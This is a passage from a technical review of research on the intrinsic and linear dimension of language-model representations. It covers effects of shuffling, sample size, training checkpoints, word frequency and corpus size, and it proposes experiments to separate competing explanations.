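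Final words may explain why the problem appears in shuffled text. Lee and colleagues cite research by Puccetti and colleagues (2022) that links outsized coordinates to tokens that are very common in the training corpus. All the coherent template sentences end with an occupation, but about 18% of the shuffled ones end with "the". If one coordinate has a value about A higher at "the" than at other words, this difference alone adds a variance of about

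0.18 × 0.82 × A² ≈ 0.15 A²

If A is large, this coordinate could then dominate the shuffled dataset but not the coherent one. Lee and colleagues do not test this explanation. An easy check would be to remove the texts that end with "the" and recalculate d.

An outsized coordinate should distort ID less. A text's nearest neighbours must be similar to it on that coordinate, but many texts in a sample of 10,000 will be, so the remaining coordinates determine which of them are closest.

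### Small samples and the participation ratio

The participation ratio (PR) also depends on the number of texts. Chun and colleagues found that small samples make it too low, for reasons that are easiest to see when every centred vector has length 1. Let Kᵢⱼ be the inner product of the vectors for texts i and j, which is 1 when i and j are the same text. The participation ratio can then be written as

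PR = N² / Σ Kᵢⱼ²

where the sum includes all N² pairs. N of these pairs match a text with itself and contribute 1 each. Different texts contribute 1/PR_true on average, where PR_true is the value for an unlimited supply of texts. For large N, this gives

1/PR ≈ 1/N + 1/PR_true

Chun and colleagues derive a more general formula with a third term, 1/Q, where Q is the number of coordinates sampled from a larger population. That term matters for brain recordings, which capture only some of the neurons. The table shows only the effect of the number of texts.

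| Number of texts | Measured PR if the true value is 100 | Measured PR if the true value is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 32 | 46 |
| 483 | 83 | 326 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 909 |

The correction leaves out the pairs that match a text with itself. It also requires different texts and coordinates in the terms that centre the data. This removes the bias from the numerator and the denominator, but dividing one by the other introduces a small new bias. In simulations with a true dimension of 50, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes, even with some noise.

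Chun and colleagues also tested the correction on a Llama 3 model, using last-token representations with 4,096 coordinates. They repeatedly drew smaller samples from 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected values were far too low, though they still showed the rise and fall across layers. Correcting only for the number of sentences worked as well as the full correction, as expected when every coordinate is available.

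The participation ratio was below ID in Pythia because a few directions hold most of the variance, not because of this bias. With 10,000 texts, the bias would lower a true value of 20 only to 19.96, so correcting for it would not make the participation ratio resemble d.

Small samples also affect d, and the correction does not apply to it. A cloud of points with equal variance in 4,096 directions has a true d of 4,056 at the 99% cutoff. With a sample of 10,000 points, the measured d would be about 3,870 according to random-matrix theory, because chance makes some directions look weaker than they are. Lee and colleagues use the same number of texts in every condition, so this should affect the absolute values more than the comparisons between conditions.

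Chun and colleagues also adapt the participation ratio to small neighbourhoods. On a simulated curved surface with added noise, their local version approached the true intrinsic dimension as the neighbourhoods shrank, while TwoNN greatly overestimated it. A formula based on linear directions can therefore estimate ID when applied locally. This suggests that d and ID may differ because d describes the whole cloud and ID describes small regions of it, as well as because d is linear and ID is not. Schulte and Rügamer argue that ID estimates themselves follow the spread of variance over linear directions, which would make the distinction between the two measures even less clear.

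### Dataset size or any added spread

If d reflects implied dataset size, equal increases in the information a dataset contains should have similar effects on d. Reducing c from 4 to 1 adds nine independent choices, or about 51 bits per sentence, whether or not the words are then shuffled. But according to the fitted slopes for a model with 4,096 coordinates, this change raises d by about 420 directions in coherent text and only about 50 in shuffled text. The rank correlation hides this difference because d rises in both cases.

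The experiment on sentence length gives a similar result. The 11-word template has nine open slots and the 17-word template has 13, so the information in each sentence rises from about 51 to 73 bits, but d levels off at around 11 words. d may follow roughly the same order as implied dataset size, but it does not grow in proportion to it.

Greater diversity of final words could also explain the effect of shuffling. The average representations of n different final words can span at most n − 1 directions. Shuffling raises the number of final words from 50 to about 650, which could add up to 600 directions. This is close to the increase of about 670 that the slopes imply, but the agreement may be a coincidence, since many of those directions could already contain variance from other sources. Osman and colleagues varied final-word diversity directly but measured only ID, so its effect on d is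 unknown. Final-word diversity cannot explain why d rises as c falls in coherent text, because the final words there stay the same.

The evidence therefore ties d to dataset size less closely than the phrase "implied dataset size" suggests. More varied text tends to produce a higher d, but any change that spreads a small amount of variance over many directions might do the same.

### What gzip misses

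Gzip is also an imperfect measure of implied dataset size, especially for shuffled text. In coherent text at c = 4, it can shorten a recurring group such as "brilliant Danish plumber feeds". Shuffling scatters these words, so gzip can no longer use the fact that one of them determines the other three.

An ideal compressor could still use this pattern. It would need 63 to 69 bits for a shuffled sentence at c = 4, with 46 for the word order and 17 to 23 for the choices, depending on whether the thirteenth slot varies independently. A coherent sentence at c = 1 has 13 independent choices and would need about 73 bits. The coherent dataset is slightly larger by this measure, but the fitted slopes give the shuffled one a much higher d. In this comparison, d does not follow the ideal compressed size, which gzip is meant to approximate.

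Gzip also misses repeats that are far apart, because its 32-kilobyte window holds only roughly 330 sentences of about a hundred characters each. If the template allows 125,000 coherent sentences at c = 4, about 390 in a sample of 10,000 repeat an earlier sentence, but only about 26 of these have a copy within the previous 330. Missing the rest makes little difference for the template, because each four-word combination recurs about once every 50 sentences, which is close enough for gzip to compress. The short window matters more for natural text, where a rare name or phrase may not recur for hundreds of pages.

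The window also makes compressed size depend on the order of the texts in the file. Sorting the sentences alphabetically would bring similar ones together and usually make the compressed file smaller. The model processes each sentence separately, so sorting would not change its representations or the values of d and ID.

Gzip treats synonyms as unrelated strings. Replacing "doctor" with "physician" in half the sentences that contain it would enlarge the compressed file but barely change the meaning. A model may represent the two words by similar vectors, so the replacement might add little variance. The eight datasets cannot show whether d would then follow the spelling or the meaning, because they all use the same word lists.

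## What training contributes to the geometry

The geometry of a trained model's representations has three possible sources. The architecture shapes representations even when the weights are random. The training corpus contributes its statistics: how often each word occurs, how often passages repeat and which words appear near each other. The model may also have learned structure that it can apply to new sentences, such as grammar or how meanings combine. Lee and colleagues' interpretation of ID depends on this learned structure, specifically on meaning.

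Checkpoints help separate these sources because an experimenter can feed the same probe dataset to a model at many points in its training. Any change in dimension must come from the model. Lee and colleagues did this with the Pythia models of 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. *Triple Phase Transitions* (2025) follows the same design, using GRIDE to estimate ID at each checkpoint and comparing the results with benchmark scores.

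### Before any learning

Even at the start of training, datasets with a lower coupling length c have a higher ID and a higher d, whether or not the words are shuffled. Lee and colleagues call this an inductive bias of the architecture, a tendency that comes from the model's design rather than its training.

This order requires no knowledge of language. With small random weights, attention gives every position nearly equal weight, so after one attention step the vector at the last word is roughly

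h = e_last + (1/T) · M · (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T)

where e_j is the starting vector of the j-th word, e_last is that of the last word, T is the number of words and M is a fixed random matrix. TwoNN probably compares each sentence mostly with others that end on the same word, and these share e_last. If the template has 12 open slots, fixing the final word leaves 11 independent choices at c = 1 but only two at c = 4, so the sum varies in more ways at c = 1. Reordering the words does not change the sum, so coupling has a similar effect on shuffled text.

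The formula may also explain why d follows gzip-compressed size early in training, when the correlation is close to 1 in most layers. Shuffling can affect h only by changing the last word, but the greater variety of last words could add hundreds of directions. An untrained network could therefore have a higher d for shuffled text without representing the new word orders that make the compressed file larger. Real untrained networks receive some information about word position, so the formula is only an approximation.

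### The change near step 1,000

Pythia's training ran for 143,000 steps, and some of the largest changes come in the first 1%. In all three models, the ID of coherent sentences with c = 1 falls sharply before step 1,000. It then redistributes across layers, ending much higher in some than in others. At about the same point, scores begin to rise on benchmarks such as SciQ, a set of science questions, and LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

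For coherent text, the difference in intrinsic dimension (ID) between c = 1 and c = 4 settles near 25 in models of different sizes, but for shuffled text it becomes much smaller. Linear dimension does not separate coherent from shuffled text in this way. Lee and colleagues infer that ID reflects surface variety at the start of training and meaning by the end.

Comparing a trained model with an untrained one gives better evidence than comparing trained models alone. The untrained network has the same architecture and is given the same texts, so the divergence must come from something the trained model learned.

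The link between d and compressed size is less stable. It weakens in many layers between about steps 100 and 1,000, then recovers by the end of training. In their appendix, Lee and colleagues conclude that the final link is learned, even though a similar one exists at the start. This doesn't fully agree with their claim in the main text that the architecture preserves surface complexity while the model learns meaning.

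Training also seems to put useful information into the weak directions that make up most of d. Li and colleagues removed the ten strongest directions from the last-layer representations of Pythia-6.9B, and accuracy on SciQ stayed at about 0.90. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 0.20, no better than guessing among four answers. The weak directions therefore hold information the model needs to answer questions, so d is unlikely to reflect only superficial variety.

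In almost every layer, the correlation between ID and compressed size is not significant at any checkpoint. But just before step 1,000, the correlations in different layers converge on about 0.5. Once shuffling lowers ID at all four coupling lengths, the correlation should be at most 0.29, so shuffling probably did not yet lower ID at all four lengths.

The texts end on the same words at every checkpoint, which is evidence that final words alone did not cause the drop. Final words could still contribute, because training may change how tightly representations cluster by final word.

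Lee and colleagues use "shuffling feature collapse" for two different results. In fully trained models, it is the fall in ID from coherent to shuffled text. In their plot over training, it is the small difference between c = 1 and c = 4 within shuffled text. The second result could occur without the first if all the shuffled datasets converged on a high ID.

### Other changes at the same time

The timing is not enough to attribute the geometry to meaning, because a model learns many things early in training. Pythia's developers also saved checkpoints only at steps 512 and 1,000 and then every 1,000 steps over this period, so changes several hundred steps apart can look simultaneous. The three models are not independent evidence for the timing. Li and colleagues note that all the Pythia models trained on the Pile in the same order, with the same training settings. A cause in the text or the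 training schedule could therefore affect all of them at the same step.

Lee and colleagues also found the dip in ID for shuffled sentences, so it is not specific to meaningful text. They found a similar change in d. Li and colleagues found that effective rank also collapses at the start of training, while the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, is still rising. In Pythia, the learning rate rises for about 1,430 steps, and the dip occurs during this period.

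In *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings*, Kataiwa, Hakaze and Ohki (2025) found that the intrinsic dimension (ID) of the vectors a model first assigns to tokens drops rapidly early in training. These vectors are the same in every context, so they cannot represent the meaning of a sequence. ID can therefore fall early in training without any change in how a model composes sentences.

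The rise in benchmark scores is also ambiguous, because scores can begin to improve while a model is still learning local word patterns. After the initial collapse, Li and colleagues saw effective rank grow two- to threefold while the model's predictions came to match the statistics of short word sequences in the corpus. They compared the model with a simple predictor that finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the corpus and predicts the next word from what followed it there. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, that stretch was five tokens or fewer in 89% of cases. Scores on SciQ improved during this phase, but most of the improvement on TriviaQA came later, as effective rank fell.

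Learning grammar may also explain the change in intrinsic dimension (ID). Lee and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2024), who found a similar change in the ID of BERT's representations when the model suddenly acquired syntax. In Pythia-6.9B, Domenichelli and colleagues found that the ID of individual excerpts changed most between training steps 512 and 8,000. Over those steps, the R² with which linguistic features predicted ID in the middle layer rose from 0.20 to 0.48, close to its final value of 0.51. But at step 8,000 the strongest predictor by far was a surface feature, the number of sentences in the excerpt. Nouns, pronouns and verbs became more important as predictors later.

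The shrinking gap for shuffled text is the hardest result to explain by a general change, because the gap for coherent text stays large. But selective attention could explain it. Suppose the last word of a shuffled sentence comes to draw on only three other words, because the rest are not where grammar would put them. At most three independent choices would then reach the last vector at c = 1, instead of 11, while the maximum at c = 4 would still be two. The gap would shrink for shuffled text, but most of the choices in a coherent sentence could still reach the last vector, because its words are in their usual places. Lee and colleagues did not measure how much of each sentence reaches the last vector, so their results fit this explanation as well as one based on meaning.

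Research on grokking links dimension more closely to learned structure that generalises. Grokking occurs when a model that already fits its training examples suddenly begins to answer new ones correctly. *Less is More* reports that the mean local dimension of the training examples falls as accuracy on new examples rises. Grokking begins at different times with different random seeds, but the two changes still coincide within individual runs, so a shared schedule is a less likely cause than it is for Pythia. However, dimension falls as these models generalise, whereas Lee and colleagues interpret the high ID of coherent text as a sign of learned features. A link between dimension and learning therefore does not show that a higher ID means more learned structure.

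### Word frequency

Corpus statistics could shape the geometry even if the model had no understanding of sentences. For example, Puccetti and colleagues found that in BERT's hidden layers, the outsized coordinates that can distort d had larger values for input tokens that are frequent in text.

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied the last layer of eight newer models and linked outlier coordinates to the prediction of frequent tokens. Pythia-12b has 36 outlier coordinates out of 5,120. Setting them to zero lowered its next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%. With only those 36 left, the model predicted 195 different tokens across 50,000 texts, and predicted "the" for 15,272 of the texts. The coordinates emerge early in training, so their emergence could also overlap with the dip in ID. But neither Puccetti and colleagues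 nor Macocco and colleagues measured the dimension of the representations.

Li and colleagues link frequency to dimension through a small mathematical model that learns to predict tokens of different frequencies and has fewer feature directions than tokens. Frequent tokens separate first, and effective rank rises as their representations spread out. Rare tokens separate later and reuse the directions that are already strongest, so effective rank falls again. This fall doesn't occur if all tokens are equally frequent or if there are enough directions for all of them.

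Unequal word frequencies can therefore help produce a rise and fall in a linear measure, even in a model that is given no sentences. This result does not extend directly to ID, and Li and colleagues describe their findings on real models as mainly correlational.

In a fully trained model, token frequency seems to explain little of the variation in ID between texts, but Domenichelli and colleagues found one hint that it matters more early in training. At step 512, the median frequency of an excerpt's tokens was among the five best predictors of its ID in an early layer of Pythia. No frequency measure was among the top five at the later checkpoints they analysed.

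### Words that occur together

Several researchers have derived the shape of representations from co-occurrence, which is how often pairs of words appear near each other. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues use this approach to explain why the representations of some sets of related words form circles or smooth curves in both simple word embeddings and transformers.

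The months are a convenient example. Suppose that how often two months occur together depends only on how far apart they are in the year. A table of these frequencies has the same pattern in every row, shifted by one place each time. For any table of this kind, the eigenvectors are waves around the year:

cos(2πqi/12) and sin(2πqi/12)

where i is the number of the month and q is the number of cycles per year. The two waves with q = 1 place the months on a circle. Waves with larger q bend the circle into further directions, up to 11 in total for 12 months. One variable, the time of year, still determines every coordinate.

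Co-occurrence can thus produce points along a curve that is locally one-dimensional but spans many linear dimensions. Lee and colleagues explain the same combination of low ID and higher d by learned features and surface variety. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues also found that the geometry survived large changes to the co-occurrence statistics. They attribute this to many words reflecting the same hidden variable, so no single pair of words is essential.

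*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies a similar approach to categories nested within broader categories. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) notes that such accounts usually describe a fixed geometry in simple models. It examines how representations change from layer to layer in real language models and finds that the average effect of attention over a corpus correlates strongly with co-occurrence.

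These accounts mainly concern how words and concepts are arranged, not the estimated dimension of a set of whole-text representations. Meaning is still relevant, since words often occur together because their meanings are related. But the accounts show that a model could acquire much of its geometry from the meanings of individual words without combining them into the meaning of a sentence.

A shuffled sentence contains the same pairs of words, so co-occurrence that ignores word order cannot by itself explain why shuffling lowers ID. A statistical explanation would have to involve order, for instance through the short word sequences that Li and colleagues studied. Shuffling breaks up these sequences and also destroys the meaning, so the loss of either could explain the drop.

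### Memorised text

Repetition in the corpus could affect geometry if a model represents memorised passages differently from new ones. In *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, Arnold (2025) compared intrinsic dimension with memorisation in GPT-Neo models of about 0.1 to 6 billion parameters. Arnold took 150-token sequences from the Pile and grouped them by how often each occurred there. A sequence counted as memorised if the model, given its beginning, reproduced the rest exactly.

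| Occurrences in the corpus | Relation between ID and memorisation |
|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | Models of all sizes memorise low-ID texts more often |
| 10 to 99 | The same but weaker in large models; slightly reversed in small ones |
| 100 to 999 | Almost none |

This does not show that memorisation lowers ID, because Arnold measured ID in BERT, and memorisation in GPT-Neo could not have affected those estimates. The more natural interpretation is that some texts are easier to memorise. In his examples, a passage from a website's privacy policy has an ID of 2.08, while a description of hippos, crocodiles and a town on a lake has an ID of 9.07. Standard legal wording may be easier to learn from few exposures.

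Arnold also measured the cloud of tokens within each text, while Lee and colleagues measured clouds with one point per text, so his results may not carry over to theirs. To test the effect of memorisation, researchers would have to measure intrinsic dimension in the model that memorised the text.

### The size of the training corpus

The closest test of corpus size comes from Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026). In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, they trained 108 small models on the Pile under different settings. In one comparison, they trained models of six sizes on 8, 32, 64 and 128 billion tokens. They measured the effective rank, a linear measure, of the last token's representation in the final layer and found no consistent trend as training tokens increased.

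The comparison is not perfectly controlled because they also used larger batches (more text per update) for the larger token budgets. The batch sizes they list imply about 122,000 updates for the smallest and largest budgets but about 244,000 for the two in between. However, batch size had little effect on this measure when they varied it alone, so these differences probably don't mask a large effect of corpus size. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, did raise the effective rank. The models had at most 75 million parameters, excluding those that represent individual tokens, so larger models might behave differently.

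Kulkarni and colleagues also found that the effective rank of the matrix that converts final representations into predictions did rise with the number of training tokens. This matrix is part of the model and does not depend on any probe dataset, so its rank does not measure the dimension of a set of texts.

For ID, the clearest evidence comes from image models. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports that models trained on larger image collections have a lower local ID. The comparison uses versions of ImageNet with roughly 1,000, 12,000 and 22,000 categories, so the larger collections also contain more kinds of image. Larger image models also have a lower ID, but in the Pythia language models ID stays level or rises slightly with model size, so the effect of dataset size may also differ between images and text.

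Domenichelli and colleagues followed one training run of the language model Apertus-8B from 210 billion to 15 trillion tokens. Linguistic features predicted ID in the middle layer with an R² that stayed between 0.41 and 0.45, even though the amount of training text grew about 70-fold. This suggests that the link between grammar and ID does not depend on continued growth in training text. But the learning rate and the number of updates also changed during the run, and ID itself could have changed while R² stayed stable.

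The kind of training also affects the geometry. Li and colleagues found that training a pretrained model to imitate example answers steadily raised its effective rank, while reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers lowered it. In *Less is More*, further training lowered the mean local dimension of the text used for that training, but not of other text. Linear and local measures may therefore respond differently to further training, although the two studies used different models and data.

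No published study appears to vary the size of a language model's training corpus, or the amount of repetition in it, and then measure ID on a fixed probe dataset. The correlation between d and the gzip-compressed size of the probe dataset is not evidence about the effect of training-corpus size, because each model's training corpus was the same for every probe dataset.

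## Experiments that could separate the readings

Varying the training corpus is one of six experiments that could help separate the readings. Four need only models that are already trained and new probe datasets, so they take fairly little computing. Lee and colleagues estimate that all their computing, including failed runs, took about ten days on one cluster. The other two require training models from scratch.

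### Controls for every experiment

Every comparison should hold constant, or at least record, whatever is already known to shift the estimates.

| Control | Confound it removes |
|---|---|
| Same N, with exact duplicates removed | Sample-size bias and zero distances |
| Same length in tokens | Higher ID and d in longer texts |
| Same final words, or one fixed token after every text | Final-word diversity |
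| Several values of k and of N | Comparing different scales or regimes |
| PCA at 90% and 99%, and the participation ratio | Results that depend on many weak directions |
| Spectral entropy beside ID | An ID that only restates the spread of variance |
| Average surprisal, and uncertainty about the next token | Predictability |
| Several independent word lists | Accidents of one vocabulary |
| The same texts in an untrained copy of the model | Effects of the architecture alone |

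Length has a large effect on ID. Baroni and colleagues found the highest ID for 100-word passages, followed by 18-word sentences, with 8- and 13-word sentences lowest. Tokens are a better unit than words for matching length, because a rare or invented word splits into more tokens.

The simplest way to match final words is to leave the last word of each sentence in place. In the template, each of the 50 final occupations then ends 200 of the 10,000 texts. By the N/k formula, this one dataset provides estimates of both variation within one final word, at k up to 128, and differences between final words, at k = 512.

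The alternative is to append a full stop to every text, so that all the vectors share a last token. But they could still cluster by the word before the full stop. Applying the neighbour test of Osman and colleagues to that word would show whether they do.

Schulte and Rügamer recommend reporting entropy-based measures alongside intrinsic dimension. They also leave the last layer out of most of their plots, because a normalisation step applied only in that layer drastically changes the vectors. Averages over layers should also exclude the last layer.

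### Predictions

The table gives the main prediction of each reading. "Familiarity" stands for the view that the measurements depend on how closely a text resembles the training corpus. In every row, the spectral account predicts that ID rises and falls with entropy.

| Experiment | Meaning and surface variety | Final-word diversity | Linguistic complexity | Familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One fixed reordering of all sentences | ID falls, d unchanged | No change | ID falls | ID falls |
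| 2. More meanings, same compressed size | ID rises, d unchanged | No change | Little change | No change |
| 3. Invented words in normal grammar | ID falls, d unchanged | No change | ID stays fairly high | ID falls |
| 4. Random word order, in a model trained on it | ID stays low | ID matches ordinary text | ID stays low | ID recovers |
| 5. Larger or less repetitive training corpus | No change between equally capable models | No change | No change between equally capable models | ID or d changes |
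| 6. Removing weak directions | Wording lost, meaning kept | Final word may be lost | No firm prediction | No firm prediction |

### One fixed reordering

Applying a single word order to all the sentences destroys their grammar without the surface complexity that random shuffling adds.

The experiment would use the 17-word template with c = 1, keep the last word in place and rearrange the other 16 words in the same way every time. The sentence about the brilliant Danish plumber might become "tiny then Danish the admires purple feeds Thai the otter brilliant tall the fluffy plumber reliable linguist". Each original sentence yields exactly one reordered sentence, so the number of distinct sentences and the frequency of every word stay the same. An ideal compressor needs about 42 extra bits to record the order once for the whole dataset, whereas random shuffling adds about 46 bits for every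 sentence.

A single reordering is not enough, because it can preserve some phrases and create new ones. The example still contains "the otter" and "reliable linguist", and it now also contains "the fluffy plumber", which has a new meaning. Twenty reorderings, each applied to a whole dataset, would average out such accidents.

This experiment is a sharper test of d than of ID. If d reflects implied dataset size, it should stay the same here, even though random shuffling raises it. A rise in d would suggest that an unfamiliar word order spreads variance over more directions without making the dataset larger.

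A second step would add variety after the grammar is gone, by giving each sentence one of R fixed reorderings, chosen at random. Raising R from 1 to 1,024 adds 10 bits per sentence. If Lee and colleagues are right, d should rise with R while ID stays low.

The amount of disorder can also vary. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* draws word orders from a Mallows model, in which the probability of an order depends on its distance from the original:

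P(order) = e^(−θ · distance) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A very large θ keeps the original order, θ = 0 makes all orders equally likely, and a very negative θ reverses the sentence. At θ = 1, "the robot paints the cat" might become "robot the paints cat the". Lowering θ in steps would show whether ID declines gradually or drops suddenly once phrases break up.

### More meanings with the same surface complexity

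A direct test of meaning would vary the number of meanings in a dataset without changing its compressed size. One way is to build a template from two kinds of slot. Synonym slots have options with nearly the same meaning, such as "doctor", "physician", "medic" and "clinician", while contrast slots have options with different meanings, such as "doctor", "lawyer", "farmer" and "clerk".

Suppose each sentence has eight slots with four options each, and every sentence ends on the same word. There are 4⁸ = 65,536 possible sentences, so specifying one takes 16 bits, and storing ten thousand distinct sentences takes about 20 kilobytes. Changing the number of contrast slots doesn't affect this size, but it changes the number of possible meanings, from 1 with no contrast slots to 65,536 with eight.

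If different wordings of one meaning form a cluster, the neighbour-counting rule for final words applies to meanings as well.

| Contrast slots | Possible meanings | Sampled texts per meaning | Neighbours compared at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | Same meaning |
| 2 | 16 | 625 | Same meaning |
| 4 | 256 | 39 | Different meanings |
| 6 | 4,096 | 2.4 | Different meanings |
| 8 | 65,536 | 1 | Different meanings |

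The useful comparison is between four and eight contrast slots at k = 128, where Lee and colleagues' view predicts that ID rises and d does not. At this k, ID describes how meanings differ if there are at least four contrast slots, but with only two it describes how the wordings of a single meaning differ. TwoNN would be a poor choice because, with four contrast slots, it would mostly compare wordings of the same meaning.

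*Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) describes a model as ignoring surface form when the vectors of two paraphrases are within some small distance ε of each other. A set of paraphrases could meet this criterion and still have a high intrinsic dimension (ID), because ID does not depend on the size of a cluster, and even a tiny cluster can vary in many directions.

If a representation were just a sum of word vectors, a simple calculation would predict the linear measures. The four equally different options in each slot span three directions, so eight slots span 24. Let the variance in each direction be 1 for contrast slots and 0.01 for synonym slots, since synonyms have similar vectors.

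| Contrast slots | d at the 99% cutoff | Effective rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 18 | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 12 | 12.7 | 12.2 |
| 6 | 18 | 18.3 | 18.1 |
| 8 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The value of d doubles between four and eight contrast slots, although the compressed size is constant. If d stayed level in a real model, it would be good evidence for Lee and colleagues' view, because adding up word vectors would not produce that result. Between two and four slots, d falls while the participation ratio rises, so the controls include more than one linear measure.

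The number of clusters grows with the number of meanings, and this alone could raise ID. To test for that, an experimenter could draw 256 meanings with 16 wordings each from both the four-slot and the six-slot versions, although their compressed sizes would then match less closely.

The other problem is that synonyms are already similar as single words, so intrinsic dimension (ID) could rise even if the model never combines the words into a sentence meaning. Repeating the experiment with the words of every sentence reordered in the same way would measure this effect. Any additional rise in the coherent version would have to come from word order.

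A stricter version would use the same words and change only their order. Baroni and colleagues point out that swapping two clauses joined by "and" leaves the meaning essentially unchanged, whereas swapping a clause with one embedded in it does not. Similarly, swapping the nouns in "The nurse sits beside the pilot" leaves the scene unchanged, but swapping them in "The nurse sits behind the pilot" changes who is in front.

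Studies of paraphrases and translations suggest that representations cluster by meaning, at least in some layers. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, found that representations of paraphrases are dissimilar in early layers and become more similar with depth. *Meaning Contracts* (2026) reports that sentences with the same meaning are closer to one another than to sentences on related topics, but only after removing a few dominant directions that mostly encode properties such as the language of the text. Literal translations lie very close together, while freer paraphrases spread out around them in consistent directions.

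*Controlled Paraphrase Geometry in Sentence Embedding Space* (2026) comes closest to the proposed materials. It uses slots to generate families of sentences with similar meanings and studies the shape of the cloud formed by each family's embeddings. It does not compare these families with equally varied sentences that differ in meaning, which is needed to separate the readings.

### Invented words and absurd sentences

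Replacing words can remove a sentence's meaning while keeping its grammar. *Effects of Structure and Meaning on Cortical Tracking of Linguistic Units*, a study of how the brain follows speech, uses materials that separate three properties.

| Text | Known word meanings | Grammar | Coherent sentence meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Absurd sentence | Yes | Yes | No |
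| Sentence of invented words | No | Yes | No |
| Word list | Yes | No | No |

Researchers call sentences of invented words "jabberwocky", after Lewis Carroll's poem. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) made them by replacing words in ordinary English sentences with pseudowords, which look like English but mean nothing, and adding regular endings. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) gave every English word its own invented counterpart. This one-to-one mapping suits a study of dimension better, because it preserves the number of distinct sentences.

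Invented words pose a problem because the model has never seen them. *Neural reality of argument structure constructions* (2022) avoids this by filling grammatical templates with random real words, as in "She traded her the epicenter". In Lee and colleagues' template, swapping nouns with nouns, verbs with verbs and adjectives with adjectives according to a fixed mapping would produce absurd sentences with almost the same compressed size as the originals. The last word should again stay in place.

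If ID depends on grammar alone, grammatical sentences that are absurd and grammatical sentences with invented words should both have an ID close to that of ordinary text. If it depends on coherent meaning, both should have a lower ID. If it depends on combining known word meanings, whether or not the result makes sense, only the sentences with invented words should have a lower ID. Lee and colleagues' view is compatible with either of the last two results, because syntax still combines word meanings in an absurd sentence, so they would need to specify in advance which result they expect.

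Desbordes and colleagues (2023) made the nearest existing measurement in *Dimensionality and Ramping*. They presented matched meaningful and jabberwocky sentences to language models and to 11 people whose brain activity they recorded. According to *GRASP*, a later study of brain recordings, the meaningful sentences produced substantially higher-dimensional brain activity.

This is weaker evidence for a link between ID and meaning than it first appears, because Desbordes and colleagues used a linear measure, according to *Effective dimensionality tracks the time-varying accessibility of input features during speech comprehension* by Cheng, Wang and colleagues. On Lee and colleagues' view, linear dimension should follow the variety of the strings, not their meaning. Cheng, Wang and colleagues also analysed a public set of recordings from 1,688 electrodes in ten people watching films, and found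 that the participation ratio rose when more information about the speech became linearly decodable. Brain signals may behave differently from model representations, but these results are a reason to measure both d and ID on jabberwocky text.

A small set of matched materials exists. *Linguistic inputs must be syntactically parsable to fully engage the language network* uses 192 twelve-word sentences, each in an ordinary, a backward, a nonsense and a jabberwocky version. This is far too few for a reliable TwoNN estimate, but the method of Domenichelli and colleagues could still give an ID for each sentence by comparing it with a large, separate reference set. The reference texts would have to be of the same kind as the sentence, because if they were ordinary excerpts, the ID of a jabberwocky sentence would describe the ordinary text nearest to it.

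### Models trained on reordered language

Unfamiliar word order is hard to distinguish from lost meaning in a model trained on ordinary text. Training separate models on different word orders would make it possible to tell the two apart.

| Training text | Probe text | Familiar order | Order carries meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Randomly shuffled | No | No |
| One fixed reordering | Same reordering | Yes | Yes, if the model has learned the rule |
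| Randomly shuffled | Randomly shuffled | Yes | No |

The last row is the decisive test. Shuffled text is familiar to a model trained only on randomly shuffled sentences, but the word order still gives no clue to who did what to whom. If familiarity explains the fall in ID, the ID of shuffled text should recover in this model, but if sequence meaning explains it, ID should stay low. The fixed reordering serves as a check because both views predict that ID will recover in that case.

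Kallini and colleagues (2024) began this line of research by training small GPT-2 models on altered versions of English, which they called impossible languages. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) extended the method to nine languages, training a separate GPT-2 model on each original and altered version. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) gives recipes for shuffled, reversed and jabberwocky corpora.

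In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how well models of different sizes learn such languages. They trained each model on one version of BabyLM, a small English corpus, and measured its perplexity on new text of the same kind.

| Word order | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.24 | 4.40 | 2.47 |
| Fixed reordering | 36.79 | 6.01 | 2.89 |
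| Random | 42.73 | 8.44 | 3.44 |

The fixed reordering remained harder than the original, by 58% in GPT-2 and 17% in the largest Qwen model. Jia and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to a shift from grammar towards meaning as models grow. But the larger models had also been pretrained on far more ordinary text, and perplexity alone does not show what a model relies on. An experiment on dimension should start all its models from random weights.

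Complete reversal may be a better check than an arbitrary reordering. In Jia and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 and both Llama models predicted fully reversed text about as well as ordinary text, with perplexities within about 1%. A model trained on reversed sentences would therefore predict them nearly as well as an ordinary model predicts English. Since reversal changes the last word, every text would need the same token added at the end.

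Small models should be sufficient, because Lee and colleagues found that shuffling lowers ID even in Pythia-14m.

### Training corpora of different size

An experiment on corpus size has to separate the amount of distinct text from the amount of training. One way to do this is to train every model on 8 billion tokens in total. One model makes a single pass over 8 billion tokens of distinct text, another makes two passes over 4 billion, and others make four passes over 2 billion and eight passes over 1 billion. All the models use the same architecture, batch size and learning-rate schedule, and are measured on the same probe dataset.

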